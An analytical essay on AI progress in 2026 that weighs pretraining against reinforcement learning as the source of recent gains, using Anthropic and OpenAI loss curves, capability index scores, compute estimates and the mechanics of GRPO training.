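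Anthropic was most concerned with whether AI had begun to speed up its own development, which would show up as a steeper slope. After interviewing the people involved, it concluded that this had not happened and that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. An outside estimate fits this conclusion. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the announcement, put the speed-up that AI gave to research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times by spring. Anthropic would have built Mythos Preview mostly in the earlier period, when the speed-up was smaller.

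Anthropic credited research for the gain and did not mention a larger training run. A company can hardly describe buying more chips as a research-sensitive advance, so at least part of the gain probably came from a new method. That method could have been a better way to pretrain, a way to make a very large run work at all, or an improvement in reinforcement learning. Observers who took Mythos Preview as proof that larger models perform better went beyond what Anthropic had written.

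### The estimate of 10^27 FLOP

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expected that scaling up "and/or improving" pretraining drove much of the progress in both Mythos and OpenAI's Spud. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes him speculating, "based on Anthropic's overall compute supply", that Anthropic trained Mythos with around 10^27 FLOP.

This kind of estimate starts from how many chips a company has and how long it could use them for training. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations (FLOP) a second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40 percent of that. At that rate, one chip does about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a run of 10^27 FLOP needs the equivalent of about 290,000 H100s. The most uncertain input is the share of its chips that Anthropic used for the run. It also needed chips to serve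 customers and run experiments, so its total supply is better evidence of how large a run it could do than of how large this run was. If it had used half as many chips, the total would be 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't determine the model's size, because 10^27 FLOP could train a model with one trillion active parameters on 167 trillion tokens, or one with three trillion on 56 trillion tokens.

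If Greenblatt's figure is right, Mythos Preview used about fifty times as much training compute as GPT-4, and a run of this size came sooner than Josh You of Epoch AI had predicted. Yet *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* finds that the long-run trend in training compute should have reached roughly 10^27 FLOP by then. A quick calculation gives a similar result. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year from about 2 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, they would reach 1.2 × 10^27 by April 2026.

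If Claude Mythos's compute was on trend, one possible explanation for its above-trend capability is that the compute trend describes the whole industry, and Anthropic had been below it. Its earlier models were fairly small by frontier standards, so catching up with the largest runs would have been an unusually big step for Anthropic. No company can repeat such a step every few months, so this explanation implies a single jump followed by a return to roughly the old pace.

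In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd similarly thought it was too early to tell whether AI progress had sped up, because Mythos was a single data point and Anthropic might have increased its training compute at a rate it couldn't sustain.

### Reasoning training as the rival explanation

The fast pace continued into the autumn. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concluded that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

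The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a simpler explanation that November in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts. Progress at OpenAI and Anthropic had sped up once each, at different times, rather than the whole frontier speeding up twice. In 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast. Almost all of that speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace through 2024, then also sped up by about a factor of two in late 2025.

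No one attributes OpenAI's bend to AI agents doing research, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. So nostalgebraist asks why we should not conclude that Anthropic's bend is the same gain from large-scale reasoning reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. This argument is aimed at METR's explanation, not the idea that larger base models help. But if it is right, it also weakens the case for pretraining, because Mythos Preview would be one point on a slope that post-training had already made steeper.

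Scores for Anthropic's models from Epoch AI allow a rough check:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 143.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 |

From June 2024 to August 2025, Anthropic gained about 12 points a year. Over the next three and a half months, it gained at a rate of 20 points a year. Most of that second period came before any sign of Mythos, so the timing supports nostalgebraist's view.

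The table also complicates the argument. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, scored 7.5 points more than the model released four months before it, so Anthropic had already had one boost from reasoning training by early 2025. A second boost late that year would have to come from doing much more of it. That is plausible, since Opus 4.5 may have had far more reinforcement learning than Opus 4.1, but the parallel with OpenAI in 2024 is weaker. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the data can't support much stronger conclusions.

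Anthropic's own index shows no such bend in late 2025. The trend's slope is 15.5 points a year when fitted to models up to Opus 4.5 and 15.7 when Opus 4.6 is included, so Opus 4.6 was still on the old trend. The bend came with Mythos Preview. The two indexes use different benchmarks and place the bend at different times, and its timing is the fact that would do most to settle the matter.

### Evidence that would separate the two

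Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, which allows a rough test of whether better reinforcement learning caused the jump. If it did, we would expect Opus to benefit too. But Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above the old trend, within the margin of error, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. I think this is the best single piece of evidence that the Mythos base model mattered, but it is not conclusive, because Anthropic may have given Mythos more reinforcement learning or had too little time to apply its newest methods to Opus.

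Larger models and more reinforcement learning should also affect the curve differently over a longer period. A single step up in model size should produce a jump, after which scores rise at the old rate. A growing investment in reinforcement learning should produce a steeper slope that lasts for as long as the company can keep multiplying that investment. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph in several ways and finds that a mixture fits well, with a jump at Mythos and then a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR's assessment is evidence against a jump alone, but if some of the rise was a jump, the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's factor of two.

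Loss figures would help more than any benchmark. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. A clear drop in loss at Mythos would show that the base model had improved, but not how much of the capability gain came from that improvement. If there were no drop, nostalgebraist's explanation would be much more likely than the alternatives.

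To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, Anthropic would have to disclose how much compute it used for each stage, or test both generations of base model with the same post-training. If the compute used for reinforcement learning rose steeply in the second half of 2025 while pretraining runs stayed the same size, post-training would explain the early part of the bend.

### Mythos 5 and the Fable models

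Anthropic seems to have kept the larger size. It released Claude Fable 5, which appears to be the public counterpart of Mythos, to the public on 9 June 2026, and later versions followed through the autumn. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) describes a graph in Kaplan's post that compares Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, alongside the remark that larger models score as better aligned. If those four names run from smallest to largest, as the first three always have, Anthropic was still selling a tier above Opus eight months after Mythos Preview. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service within months.

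Fable 5 also let outsiders score the new tier on a scale that Anthropic did not control, where it looked less dramatic. Epoch AI scored it at 162.5, just ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with margins of error several times wider than the gap. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic had not topped Epoch's index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since o1. Extending that trend from GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.1 in December 2025, gives 162.0 for the day Fable 5 came out. Even if Mythos Preview would have matched Fable 5's score in April, it would have been less than three months ahead of the industry's trend. Much of the jump on Anthropic's graph therefore came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

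Anthropic's models kept improving quickly after the company's step up in size, which does not fit a single jump. By early November Fable 5.2 had reached 179.4 on Anthropic's index, 18 points above Mythos Preview. Lifland noticed that Kaplan's post also mentions an internal model at 186.3. A commenter on the same thread puts Fable 5.2 at 173 on Epoch AI's scale, which means Anthropic's best public model had improved by about 25 points a year since June, nearly twice the industry's earlier pace.

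Some of that improvement probably came without a change to the base model. Another commenter infers from Anthropic's loss graph that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came from the same pretraining run. If so, everything Mythos 5 gained over the preview came from post-training. That would favour large base models in one way, since Anthropic could keep improving an expensive one for months and spread its cost over several releases. But the later scores would not be evidence of further gains from pretraining.

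The smaller models also kept improving. In Lifland's comparison, Opus 5.5 scored about seven points higher than Opus 5 on Anthropic's index, a gain nearly as large as Mythos Preview's over Opus 4.6. Anthropic achieved the Opus 5.5 gain without adding a new tier.

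## The pretraining loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge the leading labs' base models from benchmark scores, prices and leaks. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss for 13 of the company's base models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022. He was proposing that AI companies agree on limits to development that depend partly on loss. He acknowledged that competitors would see more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later. The two curves are the most direct evidence on whether pretraining kept improving after GPT-4.5, though neither shows how much compute any model used.

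### OpenAI's figures since GPT-3.5

OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019 and has tested models on internal code since GPT-3.5. Private code is much less likely than a public benchmark to leak into the training data.

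Three of the figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the other four from a Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). All are approximate. The perplexity is e raised to the loss. The last column is the loss divided by ln 2, which is how many bits per token a compression program built on the model would need. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a program can give short codes to the tokens to which a model assigns high probability.

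| Model | Released | Loss | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 1.30 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 1.26 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 1.30 |
| The model behind new mathematics | 2026 | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 |

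The drop from 2.48 to 2.14 applies to every token, so its effect compounds. On a typical 100-token stretch of code, the newer model gives the true text a probability about three million times higher than GPT-4 does.

OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that this was GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, and that it solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. He says he doesn't know what they will be. That range includes 0.693, or one bit per token, where a model gives the correct token even odds on average, but there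 is no reason to expect anything special at that point.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The exception in that period was GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5. GPT-6.2 Astra has a much lower loss, and an unreleased internal model from November has a lower one still.

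GPT-4.5, which many people took as a sign that pretraining had reached its limit, was the only clear improvement in OpenAI's pretraining between early 2023 and the end of 2025. OpenAI improved the models on the flat parts of the curve before and after it by other means. It took OpenAI more than a year to release another model with as low a loss, GPT-5.5, though that model was much cheaper to use.

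### How much faster the loss is falling

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR with Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out the internal model, which is sensible because the chart places unreleased models at their evaluation date, and a model would appear later if OpenAI had post-trained and released it.

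Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even that range may understate the uncertainty, because the slow early slope averages two very different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then by only 0.008 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. Comparing 2026 with those two years alone would give a ratio of about 40. When the earlier rate is close to zero, a small change in it has a large effect on the ratio.

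The rate since February is more useful, though it comes from less than a year of models. If it continued, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, reaching 0.70 to 0.68 would take roughly three years. Pachocki thinks another avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in 2026, is conceivable as soon as 2027, but he doesn't promise that the pace will last.

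### Whether the test could be misleading

OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of held-out data, according to Mowshowitz. This matters less for comparing models, because they all predict the same tokens, so an unusually hard file raises all their losses together. If the gap between two models' losses has a standard deviation of about 0.5 across tokens, the standard error of the average gap over 100,000 tokens would be 0.5 divided by the square root of 100,000, or about 0.002. The true error would be larger, since tokens in the same file tend to be easy or hard together, but it would have to be dozens of times larger to explain a fall of 0.15. The difference between GPT-4o's 0.904 and o3's 0.902, however, could easily be noise.

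A change of tokenizer is a more serious concern. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, while GPT-4o moved to o200k, which has a larger vocabulary. Mowshowitz notes a worry that OpenAI's graph may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually represents the same code in fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information and is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the code as a whole equally well. If o200k uses 3 percent fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be about 0.877 when spread over GPT-4's tokens. That 3 percent difference would be enough to hide an improvement as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Loss may therefore have fallen more in the years after GPT-4 than the graph shows.

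The same problem could explain the drop in 2026 only if OpenAI had changed tokenizers again, and there is some evidence that it hadn't. The programmer Simon Willison found an experiment by William Liu in which seven models, from GPT-5.5 to the first GPT-6 models, all had the same token count of 44,794, so they probably share a tokenizer. Liu's experiment didn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, but a new tokenizer alone could have lowered the loss from 0.876 to 0.76 only by splitting the same code into 15 percent more tokens.

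The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a different worry, that the shape of the graph is an artefact of what OpenAI measures. The test consists of code, which labs have been emphasising more when they train new models, so the loss on code could fall quickly while the loss on other text barely moved. Raschka, who is confident that pretraining is not plateauing, cites the choice of how much code to train on as an example of the "fairly boring work" that still improves it. A larger share of code would be a real improvement in pretraining, but a narrower one than the graph seems to show.

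Ivanov tested this objection on 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of their base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using only material newer than the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly. The correlation alone doesn't answer the objection, because large models predict everything better than small ones, which could hide a gradual shift towards code.

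Ivanov's main result is a better test. He estimated how fast capability rises over time among models with the same loss. The estimate hardly changed when he held loss on code constant instead of loss on web text. It would have been lower if newer models had an unusually low loss on code for their ability, so Ord's worry doesn't seem to apply to these models. But none of them is an OpenAI flagship model, and OpenAI may have shifted its data further towards code than other developers did.

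Testing on OpenAI's own codebase could also exaggerate the newer models' improvement. If OpenAI trained them on other parts of that codebase, the models would have learned the company's function names and coding habits. This would lower the loss on the held-out files without making the models any better at other people's code.

Deliberate manipulation is a smaller concern. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. The paper also mentions that a company could change its tokenizer or train for a different objective, such as predicting several tokens at once. Most of these tricks make a model look worse than it is, which would help a company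 comply with a limit on how low its loss can go, but they don't explain why OpenAI's loss fell before any such limit existed.

None of these objections is strong enough to explain the drop in 2026, and Mowshowitz also doubts that it is an artefact. The objections cast more doubt on the flat stretch before the drop, where the tokenizer may have hidden some progress, and on the idea that loss on one company's code measures general intelligence.

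### What the missing compute figures hide

Raschka would still like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. The plot uses dates instead, so readers can't tell how much of the change comes from larger runs and how much from better data and methods.

Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4.5 gives a rough estimate of the compute needed to reach a loss of 0.76. If GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, as its name suggests, the extra compute and any better methods together lowered the loss by 0.034. If every further tenfold increase lowered it by the same amount, getting from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.76 would take 3.4 more tenfold increases, or about 2,600 times GPT-4.5's compute. This assumption is generous, since scaling laws predict a smaller fall each time. Even if the change of tokenizer hid half of GPT-4.5's improvement, reaching 0.76 would take about 50 times its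 compute. That would be a run of around 10^28 FLOP, ten times Greenblatt's estimate for Claude Mythos, which was already high.

OpenAI can't have scaled up that much by the autumn of 2026. Unless GPT-4.5 was an unusually poor use of compute, better methods or data must account for a large part of the fall in loss. More code in the training data would count as better data here.

GPT-4.5 may have been a poor use of compute. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. If GPT-4.5's improvement of 0.034 was a third of GPT-4's reducible loss, that total was only about 0.10, and no model could get below a loss of 0.81. OpenAI has since gone well below that. GPT-4.5 may therefore have improved less than ten times the compute should have allowed, in which case its critics were partly right about scaling as well as cost. But the formula's exponents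 come from experiments on other text and may not suit OpenAI's code, and the tokenizer could have made the gain look smaller than it was.

The lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is unknown, which Pachocki lists among the difficulties with the measure, according to Larsen and colleagues. Any estimate of compute depends heavily on it. With the refitted exponents, if the lowest possible loss were 0.5, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would correspond to about 13 times the compute. If it were 0.7, the same fall would correspond to about 1,100 times. Nobody outside OpenAI can choose between these estimates without a series of models that the company trained with one recipe and different amounts of compute.

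### Catching up after two lost years

gw thinks the break in OpenAI's curve needs no dramatic explanation and that METR should have included this simpler account among its hypotheses. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In the spring of 2026, it fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once, which is how Greg Brockman described Spud, the base model of GPT-5.5. It also had far more chips than its old base models needed, so it could then train several larger models in quick succession. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from the base of GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest runs usually take three to four months, so there was enough time. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, only that it is the explanation others have to beat.

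SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* says that OpenAI used GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training alone drove its progress for 18 months. OpenAI's chart supports the first claim, since GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss and o3's is almost identical. Two different base models could have the same loss by coincidence, so this doesn't prove that they share one. But any changes OpenAI made to its base model between GPT-4o and o3 had almost no effect on this test, and a shared base model is the simplest explanation.

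If OpenAI has been catching up, its underlying pace is also much slower than the recent one. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, roughly 0.04 a year. If OpenAI had released its pretraining improvements as it made them, the graph might have shown a fairly steady decline at that rate, with no break. The pace since February would then be nearly four times faster than OpenAI could sustain, and the curve should flatten once it has released its backlog.

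The timing of the drop doesn't quite fit gw's explanation. If two years of research produced results in Spud, GPT-5.5 should have shown most of the benefit, but its loss was only about as low as GPT-4.5's, and most of the drop came later. OpenAI may have first used its better methods to match GPT-4.5 with a cheaper model, then trained a larger model with the same methods. The 2026 drop would then be due to both research and scale, which is close to what gw describes.

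OpenAI could have been working through a backlog and also improving its methods faster than before. Another lab's curve is more informative about whether research sped up, especially if that lab had not neglected pretraining.

### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with a loss curve that starts at Claude 1 in 2023. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss, and its capability score is well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

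The heights of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can't be compared. Each company tests on its own code, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. According to oaoage, Kaplan says that only the slopes are comparable. Even that is optimistic, because if Anthropic's tokenizer splits the same code into 30 percent more tokens, the same improvement will look 23 percent smaller on its curve. It is safer to compare each company's pace of improvement with its own earlier pace.

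In an update to its November post, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR says part of the difference may come from the years before 2026, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

This is good but incomplete support for the idea that OpenAI was catching up. Anthropic, which didn't lose those years, has the smaller break, but its loss also seems to have started falling faster. That faster fall makes it more likely that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a better base model and not just more reinforcement learning.

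At about the same time, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. 凤凰网 quotes him as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. This limit is the nearest thing to a compute figure, and the usual estimate for GPT-4.5 is about twice as high. If Mythos Preview is among these models, Greenblatt's estimate of 10^27 FLOP was at least ten times too high. But McCandlish said only "most", and a model as large and expensive as Mythos is the obvious candidate for an exception.

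McCandlish's remark suggests that Anthropic lowered its loss in 2026 mainly without record-breaking runs. It doesn't show that compute stopped mattering, because a company could scale up ninefold, from 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and still be under his limit.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan published the curve partly to argue that loss is an incomplete measure. He wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had brought big gains in capability and almost no change in loss. He supported this with scores on Anthropic's capability index, which oaoage lists:

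| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the October 2024 update) | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

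Part of Kaplan's point is true by definition. The loss is measured on the base model, so nothing a company does to the model afterwards can change it. Pachocki makes a stronger claim, reported by overfeed.news, that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. A reasoning model can solve a problem by working through many steps, but that ability doesn't make it better at predicting someone else's code.

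The same figures are also evidence that better pretraining helps. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither model was trained with reasoning reinforcement learning. Some of that gain may come from newer fine-tuning, but the lower loss is the most obvious cause, so the gain is a rough estimate of the better base's effect. The difference between GPT-4o and o1 shows roughly how much reasoning training added to the old base.

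No model in the table combines GPT-4.5's base with o1's reasoning training. If the gains from each added up, such a model would have scored 152.5, ahead of o3. GPT-5.5 comes closest, since it had reasoning training and about the same loss as GPT-4.5. But its reasoning training was more than a year newer than o1's, so its scores don't show whether the gains add up.

Ivanov's data on downloadable models gives a broader estimate. In that data, the base model's loss and the release date together explain 90 percent of the variation in Epoch's index. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models, so falling loss can account for roughly half of the best models' progress. GPT-4o and o1 are a more extreme example because OpenAI had left its base model almost unchanged.

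### Capability indices without a matching break

If a lower loss makes models more capable, capability should rise faster when loss suddenly starts falling several times faster. METR looked for this in the Epoch Capabilities Index and its own METR Capability Index, and found no break in either around the time OpenAI's loss began to drop. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind METR's index.

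Epoch AI's index began rising faster in 2024, as reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, dates the change to April and reports that the length of tasks models could complete also began growing 40 percent faster that October.

The size of the effect makes the lack of a break in 2026 more surprising. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's index. At that rate, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year. The best scores on Epoch's public index have been rising by about 16.6 points a year. The two indices aren't strictly comparable, and there is no reason to expect the rate to hold over so large a fall, but it would have been reasonable to expect some visible change.

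On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation, reported by Techkoll. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as well as in the quality of their base models. A model that uses long chains of reasoning more effectively can score higher even if its base model has hardly improved. The researchers think the balance between these two sources of progress has changed over time at OpenAI. Both indices let models use as many output tokens as they need, so their scores reflect the combined effect of base model quality and token use.

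Suppose that in 2025 a company's score rose 2 points from better base models and 14 from better use of output tokens. In 2026, it rose 10 points from better base models and 6 from better use of output tokens. The graph would be a straight line, because the score rose 16 points each year, even though the gains from better base models were five times as large in 2026.

If a better base model lets OpenAI reach the same score with fewer tokens, neither capability index will measure that part of the improvement. Some of OpenAI's results are consistent with this, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both used significantly fewer tokens on coding tasks than the models before them. But companies can also train models to be brief, and Astra saved far fewer tokens on general tests than on coding.

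The explanation's obvious weakness is that it requires one kind of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up, by about enough to leave the total unchanged. METR says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its research reports and does not necessarily represent the view of the whole organisation.

Measurement problems could also hide a break. The models with the lowest losses are only months old, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that capabilities are getting harder to measure. A capability index is a statistical scale, somewhat like IQ, so a five-point gain near the top need not represent the same amount of progress as one lower down. Anthropic's internal index did bend upwards at Mythos Preview in early 2026, so the result may also depend on the choice of tests and companies.

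METR's hypothesis would be fairly easy to test with the right data. If it is correct, the scores of models limited to the same small number of output tokens should start rising faster in early 2026.

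## Whether a stronger base model makes reinforcement learning work better

METR's hypothesis separates two sources of progress, better base models and better use of output tokens, but the second may depend partly on the first. If the same reinforcement learning achieves more on a better base, some of the gain that people credit to post-training comes from pretraining. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 shows only what reasoning training added to a single base, so researchers have to apply the same reinforcement learning to several bases to test this. Groups at universities and at Meta have been doing so since 2025, mostly with models much smaller than those of the leading labs.

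### How a model learns from a group of answers

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several separate attempts, anywhere from a few to hundreds. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

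A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the reward for one attempt and A is its "advantage". Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 1 of 16 attempts is right, that attempt has an advantage of 3.87 and each of the others has −0.26, so the update pushes the model strongly towards the correct attempt.

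If all 16 attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the group, although the lab has paid for all 16 attempts. The same happens if all 16 are right. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt and makes G attempts. They all fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. The chance of a useful group, with both right and wrong answers, is therefore:

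1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

| Success rate on one attempt | Chance of a useful group of 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 98% | 28% |

If a better base model raised the success rate on a hard problem from 0.1 to 2 percent, useful groups of attempts, meaning those with both successes and failures, would become 17 times as common. A user would hardly notice the improvement, since the model would still fail 49 times out of 50. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used 48 problems for each update, with 16 attempts at each. Raising the success rate on all 48 from 0.1 to 2 percent would increase the average number of useful groups per update from less than one to about 13.

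The bottom of the table shows that a better base also makes some problems useless, because the model already solves them nearly every time. Khatri and colleagues got better final results by permanently dropping problems the model solved in at least 90 percent of attempts. A lab with a better base therefore needs harder problems, which are expensive. According to Patel and AJ, labs recruit people with science doctorates to write hard enough questions.

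A lab can also make up for a weak base model by sampling more. With a success rate of 0.1 percent, it would need about 320 attempts per problem to get a useful group 28 percent of the time, and would have to generate 20 times as much text. Another method, DAPO, replaces useless groups with new ones until the batch is full. Yue, Chen and colleagues found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that DAPO took three to six times as many samples as other methods.

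There is direct evidence that more pretraining raises these small success rates. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at several points in their pretraining. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a single problem this is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so on hard problems the chance of a useful group of 16 is almost exactly pass@16. On school mathematics, they fitted this law:

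−log(pass@k) = E + c/C^α

C is pretraining compute, and the other numbers depend on k. With one attempt, E is about 2, so the score would level off near 14 percent however much compute went into this recipe. With 10,000 attempts, E drops to zero and the exponent α rises from 0.12 to 0.375. At that exponent, ten times the compute would raise pass@10,000 from 37 percent to 66 percent, for example. With more pretraining, the models kept gaining the ability to occasionally solve problems they had practically never solved before, even though the fitted curve for single attempts flattens. Pythia's models are weak by today's standards, and a better recipe would have a different limit.

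### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to argue that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what its base model can do. They compared open base models, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained with reinforcement learning, taking up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

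They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and followed its scores on competition problems that they had kept out of training:

| Training updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on a single attempt, while the share of problems the model could solve at all fell by about five percentage points. In a separate comparison on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's success. When Yue and colleagues read its answers to 25 school problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

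They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but doesn't give it new ones. If so, the base model sets the limit, and a lab that reaches that limit needs a better base. But the need for a better base is an inference, since the experiments compared each base model with its own trained version and didn't test whether a better base leads to a better model after reinforcement learning.

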